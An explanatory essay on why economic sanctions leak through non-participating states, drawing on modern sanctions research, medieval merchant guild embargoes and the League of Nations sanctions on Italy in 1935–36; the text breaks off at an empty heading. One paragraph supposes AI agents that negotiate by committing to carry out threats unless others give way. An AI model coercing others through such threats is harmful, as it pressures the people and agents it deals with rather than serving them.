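# Why sanctions against aggressors leak through states that do not take part, and what that implies for boycotts of coercive AI agents

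## What economic sanctions are and how trade leaks around them

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more governments (the senders) place on trade, finance or other dealings with a foreign state, firm or person (the target), usually to change its conduct and sometimes to punish it. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) count about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. Their database goes back to 1950 and holds 1,547 cases. Sanctions of some kind affected 26.8% of world trade in goods from 2020 to 2023. The United States accounts for almost half of the active cases in most years, with the European Union a distant second.

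A sender has direct authority only over trade under its own jurisdiction. Some other countries generally keep trading with the target, often at a profit that exists only because of the sanction. An outsider is a country that could trade with the target and does not join the sanction. Leakage is the part of the blocked trade that reaches the target anyway, through outsiders or through rule-breakers among the senders. Much of the argument over whether sanctions work is about how much leakage it takes for the target to stop caring.

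### What each measure does

A full trade embargo stops all trade between sender and target. Governments more often ban only part of it. An export ban keeps the senders' goods, such as fuel, machine parts or computer chips, out of the target, which must then buy them elsewhere, make its own or go without. Under an import ban, the senders stop buying the target's goods, such as oil or tobacco, so the target earns less foreign currency to pay for its own imports. The two bans do much the same harm to a country that can neither borrow abroad nor draw on savings there, since it can import only what its exports pay for.

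*The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) separates financial sanctions into two kinds. Some stop the target from borrowing, saving or investing abroad, so that it can no longer spread the cost of a bad year over several good ones. Others shut its banks out of the systems that carry international payments, such as SWIFT, the network that most banks use for cross-border transactions. These payment sanctions can affect some of the target's trade with countries that never joined. A legal sale of oil to such a country may still fall through because the buyer has no practical way to pay.

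Complete trade embargoes have almost disappeared, probably because they harm bystanders and the countries that impose them. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, they covered about 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003, and roughly 80% of the sanctions regimes in force in 2023 did not directly restrict trade. So when a coalition announces sanctions, its own members can usually still lawfully do a good deal of trade with the target.

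Sanctions are meant to make a target give up something the senders want, such as a piece of territory or a weapons programme, by making refusal worse for it than conceding. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a formal model in which a dominant power can demand, at most, as much as the target would lose by being cut off. Leakage lowers that limit. If a sanction would have reduced the target's income by 10% but leakage shrinks the loss to 3%, the senders can extract only concessions that the target values at up to 3% of its income.

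Even without leakage, sanctions that hurt a target's economy may not change its policy. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a slow convergence in which political scientists came to accept that sanctions do real economic harm, and economists came to accept that such harm often changes nothing. Leaders, especially autocrats, can shift the burden onto people who have no say. Itskhoki and Ribakova point out that a coalition may also punish one aggressor to deter the next, and that ideally the threat is so severe and credible that nobody ever tests it. Leakage weakens this deterrent too, since would-be aggressors can see how well the last one managed.

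### Four ways through

Trade gets past a sanction by four routes, and they call for quite different remedies.

The simplest leak is trade between outsiders and the target. An outsider that sells to the target breaks no promise and usually no law. In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early studies cases in which this trade grows large enough to make up for what the senders withhold, which he calls sanctions busting. Most of it is done for profit by private traders whose governments protect or at least tolerate them. A rarer kind of sanctions buster, known as a black knight, helps the target for political reasons and often spends its own money to do so, as the Soviet Union did when it aided Cuba.

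Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, in Cato Unbound, explains the economics of sanctions busting for profit. Sanctions create shortages and gluts inside the target and remove the sender's firms as competitors, so traders move to whichever third country offers the best base for exploiting these conditions. The target still pays a premium, but dealing with a few large busters costs it less than finding new partners all over the world. Among nearly a hundred American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, success in a given year was 30% less likely when the target had the support of a single trade-based buster that year. Busters may not have caused all of this difference, because a rich or well-placed target will attract traders and withstand pressure for the same reasons. Early also found that close military allies of the United States were far more likely than other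 countries to become busters.

Rerouting sends blocked goods to the target through a third country. Early describes seeing scores of wooden cargo boats in Dubai in 2005, stacked with American products bound for Iran, a country American firms could not lawfully supply. Payments can also go through a third country. When the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT in the spring of 2012, Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira, kept the lira in Turkish banks and bought gold with them. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After the press noticed, the gold began to go through Dubai, and Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Every step up to Dubai was legal, and couriers carried much of the gold in their hand luggage, since Emirati rules let a visitor bring in up to fifty kilograms.

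Firms inside the sender states also have a motive to evade sanctions, because they lose customers to foreign rivals. Early lists smuggling, fraud, money laundering and relocation among their responses, and suspects that Halliburton, the American oil-services company, had such motives when it moved its headquarters to the Emirates after congressional investigations into a subsidiary's business with Iran. Goods can also leak through sender states that are too weak to police their borders. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, recounts how the United Nations Security Council imposed universal trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in May 1992 and admitted six months later that they were not working. A tighter regime followed, with customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian assets, but Drezner cites a report that more than a thousand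 laden trucks still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week.

Backsliding is the open version, in which a government that agreed to the sanction withdraws from it or stops enforcing it. Drezner's example is the grain embargo that President Carter declared against the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after the announcement, the other main exporters (Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina) promised to limit their sales and not to exploit the gap. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina dropped out and by April 1980 had signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada also raised their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan ended the embargo three months after he took office.

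Inspectors and fines can keep smuggling small by making it expensive, but they don't stop a member government from deciding to leave the coalition. The coalition could threaten to sanction any member that defects, but Drezner doubts it would follow through, because sanctioning a member that has already left would be costly and achieve little. He thinks inducements work better. Against outsiders, the usual tool is the secondary sanction, a penalty on third parties for dealing with the target. The United States passed two such laws in 1996, one aimed at foreign companies that invested in Cuba and the other at those that invested in Iran or Libya, and its allies protested.

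### How much a leak is worth

How much a leak matters depends heavily on what is being traded. Wheat from one country will do about as well as wheat from another. Suppose the target imports 10 million tonnes a year at $200 a tonne, the senders used to supply 6 million of them, and outsiders will fill the gap if the target pays 25% more for all its imports. The target still gets all its wheat, and its only loss is that the import bill rises from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The senders sell their 6 million tonnes to the customers the outsiders have stopped supplying. Similarly, if the senders refuse to buy a target's oil, the target finds other buyers and loses only the discount it has to give them. Itskhoki and Ribakova regard commodity exporters that do not depend on foreign finance as particularly hard to hurt, provided that many countries stay outside the coalition.

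Drezner cites a result from trade theory on how large a sanctioning coalition must be, which he credits to Gardner and Kimbrough's *The Economics of Country-Specific Tariffs* (1990). Where goods are interchangeable, only a sender with more than half of the productive capacity for a good can affect the target's terms of trade, meaning the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys. The paper uses a three-country model of tariffs, so one half is best taken as a rough minimum. The share needed against a small target is much higher. If the target buys 5% of the world's wheat, countries outside the coalition that grow 5% of it could in principle ship the target their entire crop and feed themselves on imports from the senders. The senders would need more than 95% of world output to cause a shortage there. Real trade has more friction than this, but a smaller target still calls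 for a larger coalition.

Most manufactured goods and nearly all financial services are less interchangeable than wheat. A German machine tool and a Chinese one do similar jobs and are not the same tool. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$: if one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers cut the quantity they buy from it, relative to the other, by about $\sigma$ per cent. A high $\sigma$ means that buyers switch easily. If $\sigma$ is constant and greater than 1, the cost of a given level of satisfaction from a basket of suppliers is

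$$P=\Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i^{\,1-\sigma}\Big)^{1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $p_i$ is the price that supplier $i$ charges and $a_i$ is a weight for how much the buyer values its version. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Now let suppliers with a combined share $s$ refuse to sell. This $s$ is the participation share, the fraction of the target's normal supply that the senders control. Their terms drop out, a fraction $1-s$ of the sum remains, and the cost index goes up by the factor

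$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}=(1-s)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression for the price of a country's basket of foreign suppliers after a dominant power withholds what it controls. In their estimates, they set $\sigma$ at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for finance. The table gives the factor for those two values and for 5.

| Participation share | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=6$ (goods) | $\sigma=1.78$ (finance) |
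|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 1.46 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 1.58 | 19 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 2.51 | 367 |

With $\sigma=5$, a coalition that controls half of the target's supply raises the target's costs by 19%, which is unpleasant but survivable. At 90% the rise is 78%, and at 99% it is 216%. The rise depends only on the share of supply left outside the coalition, and each halving of that share multiplies costs by 1.19. Going from 98% to 99% therefore raises costs by the same proportion as going from 0% to 50%. A coalition at 90% has done most of the diplomatic work but achieved rather little of the effect.

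Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) illustrate the point in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* by comparing control of 95% of an input with control of 85%. At 95% the target has almost nowhere else to go, while at 85% it has enough of an alternative to bargain. They infer that a rival provider with only 10% of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of what a dominant power could do to it. By the same reasoning, most of the damage to American financial leverage would come as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10% of the market, well before it rivalled the dollar. Finance matters so much in their account because the United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries buy, and good substitutes are scarce.

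The table rests on three assumptions. One is that the target can't make goods at home, since the formula covers only foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues add home production separately, treating home goods as a poorer substitute for the foreign basket than foreign suppliers are for one another. Their elasticities are 6 among foreign suppliers and 3 between home and foreign goods. With these, a country that spends 30% of its goods budget abroad would see its overall cost of goods rise by about 4% if it lost half of its foreign supply, about 10% if it lost 90%, and about 20% if it lost all of it. Home production therefore makes the increases at the bottom of the table much smaller, and even a total cut-off raises costs by a finite amount. Losing the last tenth of foreign supply still accounts for almost half of the increase from a total cut-off.

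The formula also fits a period of a year or two better than the first weeks of sanctions, because it assumes the target can rearrange its purchases freely. In the first weeks, factories stand idle for lack of one part.

The assumption that matters most for leakage is that outsiders' prices do not change. Clayton and colleagues justify it by treating the target as too small to move world prices. If the remaining suppliers all charge more, the factor in the table rises in proportion. With $\sigma=5$, a participation share of 90% and a 25% premium, the target's cost rises by a factor of 2.22 instead of 1.78. The remaining suppliers earn that premium, which gives them an incentive to keep selling to the target.

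### Why a fuller coalition is harder to hold

If the target keeps spending the same total on a good, the remaining suppliers' sales double when the coalition controls half of the market, rise tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Few of them could deliver that much at the old price. If they cannot expand at all, the price rises instead. For example, if ten equal suppliers each sell the target 10 units at a price of 1, the target spends 100. If five suppliers leave and the target still spends 100, only 50 units remain for sale and the price doubles. If nine leave, the last one sells its 10 units at a price of 10.

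Suppose a member of the coalition is thinking of leaving. If four of the ten suppliers never joined, it would be the fifth seller and would get a price of 2. If all ten had joined, it would be the only seller and would get 10. Every government the senders recruit therefore raises the reward for leaving. Actual premiums also rise as the coalition grows, but they are far smaller than in this toy market because other suppliers usually have something to spare; Argentina got 25%. Drezner adds two more reasons why members of large coalitions are tempted to leave. It is harder to watch everyone, and each member can tell itself that its own contribution hardly matters.

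That last belief is badly wrong when a coalition is nearly complete. With $\sigma=5$, if one supplier with 9% of the market defects, the participation share falls from 99% to 90% and the rise in the target's costs falls from 216% to 78%. The defector is well paid for removing most of the sanctions' effect on those costs.

But governments also care about how they look, and Drezner, citing the political scientist Lisa Martin, observes that joining becomes more attractive as more states join. No government wants to be the only one selling grain to an invader. The grain exporters reached their joint promise this way, and even a reluctant Argentina signed up because it believed the others were serious. Once one member sells openly, though, it is much less embarrassing to be second, and domestic lobbies that want the trade back can point out that the sanction isn't working anyway. A coalition can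 look imposing while each member's commitment to it is, in Drezner's phrase, "wafer-thin". Whether the incentive to join outweighs the premium from selling is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend on how much the members expect of one another.

### Why the target waits

The target can take the coalition's chance of collapse into account when deciding whether to concede. Suppose that the disputed territory is worth 10 to the target, that the sanction costs it 3 a year, and that the coalition has a one in two chance of collapsing in any given year. The sanction will last two years on average, so holding out costs about 6 (ignoring that later costs weigh less than present ones), and the target does better to wait. If the yearly chance of collapse were one in ten, the same sanction would last ten years on average and cost 30, so the target would do better to concede at once. A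 single sender that imposed only half the yearly cost, 1.5, with the same one in ten chance of giving up, would impose an expected cost of 15, which would also be enough to make the target concede.

In Drezner's data, coalitions with no international organisation behind them won fewer concessions than senders acting alone. He explains this puzzling pattern by noting that a state that joined reluctantly is more likely to leave, and that the target knows which states those are. The target can also speed up the collapse, as the Soviet Union did when it made Argentina an offer. A 25% premium on one supplier's grain pays partly for the grain and partly for breaking the embargo for everybody, so even a premium several times as large may be a bargain for the target.

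Holding out against sanctions hurts the target and does not always work. Early's estimates suggest that targets without help from sanctions busters were most likely to give in between the fourth and the tenth year. A target that expects sanctions can also prepare for them. Itskhoki and Ribakova note that a mild sanction meant as a warning gives the target time to do so before a severe one, which is how they read the years between Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

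The same question arises for AI agents, programs that negotiate and trade on behalf of people or firms. An agent might commit in advance to carrying out a threat unless others give way, and the other agents and their developers might respond by refusing to deal with it. If some of them keep dealing with it, the agent is like the grain buyer who has one willing seller.

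## Medieval merchants' embargoes against rulers

A merchant who took wool or cloth to a foreign city in the Middle Ages depended on the city's ruler to keep him safe. The ruler had usually promised to do so, but he could break the promise with little fear of an army, because walled cities were much easier to defend than to attack. He could seize the merchant's goods, charge more than the agreed toll, or let a mob rob him, and usually all the merchant could do was stop coming.

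Merchants could sometimes make a ruler back down by trading elsewhere. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants, a 10% tariff where Islamic law allowed 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. But he had overcharged all of them, so they had a shared reason to stay away. A ruler who robs a few merchants and treats the rest well is much harder to punish, because the rest have no complaint against him.

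Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, try to explain how merchants managed to punish such rulers anyway. They point to the merchant guild, an association that supervised its members' trade abroad and could order them to stay away from a city. In some towns the guild and the town government were nearly the same body, but no state had authority over all the merchants who met in a foreign port. Greif later reworked the paper as "Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State", a chapter of a 2006 book.

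### What the ruler stands to lose

Suppose that $x$ merchants visit a city each year and that their trade is worth $f(x)$ in total. This value rises with the number of merchants until trade reaches its efficient volume, then falls. The ruler takes a toll $\tau$ on each pound of trade and spends $c$ protecting it, so he keeps $\tau-c$. If he stops protecting some of the merchants, he still collects their tolls and saves the cost of protecting them. The gain could equally be loot. Let $\gamma$ be the present value to him of £1 a year, starting next year.

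Suppose $x$ merchants bring trade worth $f(x)=2x-x^2/100$ thousand pounds a year. Trade then peaks at £100,000, with 100 merchants. If the ruler charges a 6% toll and spends 4% on protection, he clears £2,000 a year. Let $\gamma$ be 3, which means he is rather impatient, or unsure how long he will rule.

If he abandons one merchant, he saves £40. Suppose that only the victim stays away afterwards. The other 99 merchants bring £99,990 of trade, so the ruler loses 20 pence a year, worth 60 pence today. He should obviously cheat. In general, cheating a few merchants pays whenever

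$$c\,f(x)>\gamma(\tau-c)\,x f'(x),$$

where $f'(x)$ is what one more merchant adds to the value of trade. At the peak this is zero, so cheating pays however high the toll is and however patient the ruler. In smaller markets each merchant's custom is worth more. With up to 50 merchants in the example, the ruler loses at least as much from one angry merchant as he saves by cheating him, and nobody needs a guild.

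Gossip increases the ruler's loss, but not enough to deter him. If the victim persuades four friends to stay away too, the loss is worth £15, still well below £40. Deterring him would take nine absent merchants, or 26 if 1,000 smaller merchants shared the same trade. Greif and his co-authors treat merchants as infinitely small, in which case no fixed number of friends per victim is enough.

### Why an announcement is not enough

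Now suppose a guild can tell every merchant about the abuse and call an embargo, and its chance of discovering the abuse equals the share of merchants cheated. If the ruler cheats ten merchants, he saves £400 but runs a 10% risk of losing all his trade, which is worth £6,000 to him. The expected loss is £600, so he does better to stay honest. The ruler now has to weigh the average value of a merchant instead of the value of the last one to arrive. Honesty pays as long as $c\le\gamma(\tau-c)$, even at the peak.

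But this assumes that the other merchants stay away once the guild has called the embargo. They do in one possible equilibrium, where everyone expects the ruler to rob anyone who comes, and he does so because he expects no further trade whatever he does. Greif's chapter rejects this equilibrium as implausible, since a city desperate for trade would surely welcome embargo-breakers. As with the grain exporters of 1980, merchants who return are offered better terms when fewer others are trading.

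In the example, up to 50 merchants can return safely, because at that number the ruler again values each one's trade enough to protect him. These 50 are half of the merchants, but they bring £75,000 of trade, three quarters of its full value. The ruler's income therefore falls only from £2,000 to £1,500 a year. Losing that £500 a year is worth £1,500 to him, so a 10% chance of the loss has an expected cost of £150, which is too little to stop him from abandoning ten merchants to save £400. Even if the guild always found out, the leaky embargo would protect ten merchants but not forty, because abandoning forty would save him £1,600.

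The guild therefore had to punish its own members for trading with the target. It could often do this by expelling them from valuable privileges at home, such as a monopoly of retail trade or freedom from tolls. Flemish merchants agreed in 1240 that anyone who defied their decisions could no longer sell, lodge, eat or ship goods with the rest. Anyone who ignored the ostracism was fined five shillings, which discouraged merchants from dealing with an offender out of sympathy. A complete embargo also helps the merchants bargain. In the example, it would keep the ruler honest at a toll of about 5.3%, so they could safely pay him less than 6%.

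### Tabriz and Bruges

In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, a city on the route from the Black Sea to Persia and beyond, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders. Genoa forbade its merchants to trade there. Three years later a Genoese merchant, Tommaso Gentile, fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China, left his goods with his companions and went home by the shortest road, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to make the journey and he had carried no merchandise. It presumably took violations by active traders seriously, since it investigated even a sick man who was not trading.

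In 1344 the embargo led the ruler to promise compensation and good treatment. Genoese traders flocked back, but many were robbed and killed, and losses came to 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they refused to rely on his word. The embargo won a promise but did not make the ruler keep it, which is a problem for the theory that fear of another embargo keeps rulers honest.

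German merchants had an office in Bruges, called a Kontor, which any visiting German could join. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they moved their trade to Aardenburg with most of the other foreign merchants. Two years of negotiation produced a new agreement, which Bruges honoured for the other foreigners but not for the Germans. Greif's explanation is that the Kontor could command only the Germans who were in Bruges, while those at home were free to come and take their place.

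After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, a group of German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and a chronicler reports a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor (a trading post abroad). In 1307 German merchants left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and by 1309 the city had accepted terms that it kept for decades.

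When relations broke down again in the 1350s, the league of German towns known as the Hansa took control of the Kontor. It declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened any town or merchant who disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to break the coalition by offering privileges to Cologne, a member, and to Kampen, an outsider. Kampen accepted and Cologne refused. Grain grew scarce in Bruges, according to Museumsfernsehen's museum film *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had conceded almost everything.

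Greif interprets these episodes as a coalition learning to discipline its members, with the expulsion of Bremen as the turning point. The dates fit that interpretation, but there are too few embargoes to show that expulsion caused the change.

### Did expulsion do the work?

von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, go back to the same standard history of the Hansa and come away doubtful. Bremen's merchants had old connections and privileges of their own in Scandinavia, Flanders and England. They traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years and applied for readmission only in 1358. No other town lost its membership for refusing to join an embargo. When the Prussian towns stayed out of the embargo of Flanders in 1388, the Hansa deliberately did not expel them, and they went on trading there. In 1451 Cologne openly sold wine to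 Flanders during another embargo, and the Hansa narrowed the ban to Flanders and Flemish cloth.

Expelling individual merchants worked no better. The Hansa expelled Christian Kolmer for dodging its rules on English excise duties. He became an English subject, kept trading and made trouble for his old colleagues. Expulsion does little harm to a merchant whose new hosts will give him privileges, and a city under embargo has good reason to offer them.

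In their view, compensation kept the embargoes from breaking down. A ruler who could end an embargo by paying did not need traders willing to break it. Guilds normally called off an embargo once the ruler had paid for the damage, and the accounts of Bruges record such payments to German merchants, including £8,000 (in Flemish pounds) in 1438 for murders in the port of Sluis.

In the earlier example, the ruler has cheated ten merchants, and the guild demands £400 in compensation, which wipes out his gain. Suppose 50 of the 100 merchants break the embargo. If he protects them and settles for their trade alone, his income is worth £6,000, including this year's. If he takes their tolls, leaves them unprotected, then pays the compensation and gets all 100 merchants back, he makes £4,500 now and £6,000 later, less the £400, for a total of £10,100. Merchants thinking of breaking the embargo should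 therefore expect to be robbed, so they stay at home even if no one threatens to expel them. This assumes that the guild won't avenge members who broke its embargo.

The argument explains why compensation features so heavily in the settlements, but it also implies that a city under embargo will pay at the first opportunity and cheat anyone who comes in the meantime. Bruges, however, held out for about two years after 1358 and spent part of that time trying to attract Cologne and Kampen. The Prussians traded in Flanders after 1388 under special concessions. Neither Kampen nor the Prussians seem to have expected to be robbed. Von der Fehr and Harbord also give a simpler explanation, that towns joined embargoes when it suited them. The embargo of 1388 still secured £11,100 in damages, but only after four years and after the Hansa had dropped many of its other demands.

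A target can also use force to stop an embargo before it starts. When the Kontor told German merchants to leave Bruges in 1377–78, the city arrested them and seized their goods, and the Kontor backed down.

A guild also could not expel merchants who had never belonged to it. Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, point out that most large trading centres had half a dozen foreign guilds, which were usually rivals. When Pisa embargoed Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When Venice later boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants of smaller nations filled the gap. Dessí and Ogilvie also report that merchants both inside and outside the Hansa smuggled goods into Bruges after 1358. They acknowledge that a partial embargo could still hurt where the guild controlled goods without close substitutes. Norway, cut off from German grain, was in roughly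 that position.

### What the guilds were for

In *The Economics of Guilds*, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014) argues that guilds let their members and political elites take a larger share of the economy at everyone else's expense, and she rejects the idea that guilds existed to make trade safe. Her 2011 book makes the same case for merchant guilds and argues that they called embargoes only to extend their own members' privileges, never to make commerce safer in general.

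Her paper with Dessí gives the evidence. Most merchant guilds were local bodies that hardly traded abroad, so protection from foreign rulers can't explain why they formed. They all had a monopoly over local trade, which they paid the ruler for. The ruler got a fixed sum from people who knew the business, without having to leave a cut for tax collectors. Guilds also caused a good deal of the violence they are supposed to have prevented. In 1171, for example, rival merchants from Venice destroyed the Genoese quarter in Constantinople, an attack that Greif cites as proof of how insecure trade was.

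Greif and colleagues had already asked why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants to organise against them if guilds were only cartels. They answer that merchants can trust a ruler they can punish, so he gets more trade and more tolls. They also argue that a cartel would have reduced trade, whereas trade grew once merchants had secured their rights. Genoa's trade with North Africa, for example, had never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. It reached 1,057 lire after a treaty in 1161 that guaranteed security but barely cut customs duties.

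Dessí and Ogilvie give other reasons why rulers welcomed the guilds, such as their wartime loans and their use as a counterweight to the nobility. They also object that nobody has shown that guarantees to guilds made trade safer than guarantees to individual merchants. The Genoese figures don't settle this, because they show only that trade grew after a treaty. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed its competitors and held trade back.

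The two accounts of the monopolies are easier to reconcile than they appear. Members feared expulsion only if membership was valuable, which it was partly because the guild kept others out of the home market. If Greif is right about how guilds enforced their embargoes, the discipline that protected merchants abroad depended partly on monopolies that harmed customers and excluded traders at home.

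## The League of Nations' sanctions on Italy, 1935–36

The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920 to keep the peace, tried to settle in advance who would join an embargo, a question the Hansa had to argue over with its towns each time. Article 16 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, obliged members to cut off all trade and finance at once with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty. It also obliged them to stop the aggressor's dealings with countries outside the League. If members had fully carried out both duties, Italy would have had no outsiders to trade with.

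*The economic weapon* (Mulder, 2022) describes how the mere threat of a blockade turned back a Yugoslav incursion into Albania in 1921 and stopped a border war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. Fascist Italy was a much larger target. During 1934 and 1935, its dictator, Benito Mussolini, assembled nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 support staff in Eritrea and Somalia, the Italian colonies on Ethiopia's borders. He invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935.

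### Who condemned Italy and who stayed out

Four days later, fourteen members of the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The Assembly, where every member had a seat, took up the finding on 9 October. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* reports a vote of fifty to one, with Italy's friends Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining, but EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* says those three sided with Italy against the finding.

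The Assembly took no vote. Its president told delegates that he would hear objections and treat silence as agreement, according to the minutes reprinted in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936). Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, protested that silence was no sign of consent. Austria and Hungary each stated objections. Albania did not speak at that stage. One delegation, which the president did not name, had asked to speak later because its chief was away. It may have been Albania's, since Albania was still applying none of the sanctions in January.

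The Austrian delegate said his country owed Italy gratitude for defending its independence at a critical moment. He also worried that sanctions would hurt small, indebted economies like Austria's. Hungary's delegate said that exports to Italy were supporting his country's finances. Switzerland accepted the finding in silence, then explained that its neutrality limited what it could do, and kept buying Italian goods.

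Three large powers were outside the League. The United States had never joined, and Germany and Japan had walked out in 1933. Japan left after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria, though the League had imposed no sanctions for it. Aloisi cited this in his speech and asked why Italy should be treated differently.

### The four measures

A committee of member governments adopted the sanctions on 19 October, and they took effect on 18 November, more than six weeks after Italy invaded Ethiopia. The first measure banned arms sales to Italy, while the League lifted an earlier arms embargo on Ethiopia. The others banned credit to Italy, purchases of Italian goods, and sales of certain war materials to Italy. Members also suspended their clearing agreements with Italy, under which two countries set their purchases from each other against their sales and so needed little foreign currency.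 League experts counted how many governments had put each measure into force by the end of January 1936.

| Measure | Governments that accepted it | Governments applying it |
|---|---|---|
| No arms to Italy | 52 | 50 |
| No loans or credit | 52 | 48 |
| No purchases of Italian goods | 50 | 44 |
| No sales of listed materials | 51 | 47 |

The experts' country-by-country list, which Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs also reprints, has 43 governments applying all four sanctions. Nine of the 52 participants did not, so EBSCO's claim that more than a quarter refused to apply the sanctions in full looks overstated. Eight of the nine were Latin American governments, several of which were waiting for their parliaments. Uruguay's delegate had warned that his country had many Italian immigrants, whom people regarded with sympathy. The ninth, Switzerland, left out the ban on Italian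 goods. Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay applied no sanctions.

Under a fifth proposal, members promised to support those that lost trade through the sanctions, which is similar to the inducements Drezner recommends for holding a coalition together. South Africa went a little further and promised not to offer trade concessions to League members that stayed out of the sanctions, a very mild penalty.

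The fourth measure listed transport animals, rubber, tin, nickel, aluminium, iron ore and scrap iron, but not steel, pig iron, copper, cotton, coal or oil. Ristuccia explains in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* that the list covered only goods that Italy mainly bought from League members. There seemed little point in banning goods that the United States would sell to Italy anyway. In November a French delegate suggested adding copper, but withdrew the idea when a Spanish delegate pointed out that the main producers were Germany and the United States.

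Winston Churchill later mocked the League for banning exports to Italy of aluminium, almost the only metal Italy had to spare, and of iron ore and scrap, which Italian industry hardly needed while it could still buy steel and pig iron. Fear of leakage had weakened the sanctions before any goods leaked. Members could also join at little cost. Time reported that Sweden happily gave up Italian fruit and wine but hesitated to restrict its own exports, which included timber, pulp, iron and steel. By January Sweden was applying both the import and export bans, but the export ban left out most of what it wanted to sell.

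### Draining Italy's gold

Britain and France expected the ban on Italian goods to put the most pressure on Italy. Italy had to import nearly all its fuel and many of its raw materials. With its credit closed off and its export earnings cut, it would have to pay in gold until the war became too expensive. Mulder quotes a British official who said Mussolini would pay "through the nose". The League therefore exempted gold and silver from the ban, which left Italy free to spend its reserves in the sanctioning countries' markets.

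Under this plan, an outsider's effect depended on whether it sold to Italy or bought from it. An American firm that sold Italy cotton for gold undermined any ban on exports to Italy but helped to drain the Bank of Italy's reserves. The outsiders that could defeat the plan were those that bought Italian goods or lent Italy money, because they gave it the means to pay for imports.

Few of the states outside the sanctions seem to have stepped in as buyers. The Manawatu Standard's *Sanctions Policy* (1936), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of the League's trade returns, reports that German purchases from Italy rose considerably in December and then fell in January. Austria's purchases were roughly steady over the winter, and Switzerland's dropped slightly. Yugoslavia, which took part in the sanctions and had a long border with Italy, almost stopped buying. In total, 39 countries bought 17.6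 million gold dollars' worth of Italian goods in January 1935 and a little over half as much in January 1936. The total would have fallen much less if outsiders had been replacing the lost customers.

Italian goods could also reach the sanctioning states through a third country. League members treated goods as Italian unless at least 25% of their value came from work done after they left Italy. Italian silk worth £75 could therefore enter Britain legally once a Swiss dyer had turned it into cloth worth £100. The League's experts proposed raising the threshold, perhaps to 50%, partly because customs officers could recognise a large amount of foreign work more easily than a small one. The experts put off a wider inquiry into diverted traffic until they had more documents, and did not estimate how much trade passed through third countries.

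The plan's weakness was that Italy could also import less. Its government had controlled imports through licences and quotas since 1934, so it already had the means to cut them. In the League's returns for 47 countries, exports to Italy in December fell from 27.5 million gold dollars in 1934 to 21.4 million in 1935, while purchases from Italy fell from 21.0 million to about 16.7 million. Italy's trade deficit with these countries, which it had to cover by other means, shrank from about 6.6 million to 4.7 million. One month is weak evidence, especially as members were still letting in goods that they had paid for before 19 October, but the sanctions had not widened the deficit that December.

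Italy's reserves fell from 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to 3.9 billion on 20 October 1935, and to 2.2 billion by August 1936, according to TWL Ethiopia. More than half of the fall came before the sanctions began, and the reserves fell no faster in the ten months after October than in the ten months before. At that pace, the 3.9 billion would have lasted until about the autumn of 1937. The real outflow must have been somewhat greater, because Italy was topping up the reserves with gold collected from its citizens.

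### Where Italy bought its supplies

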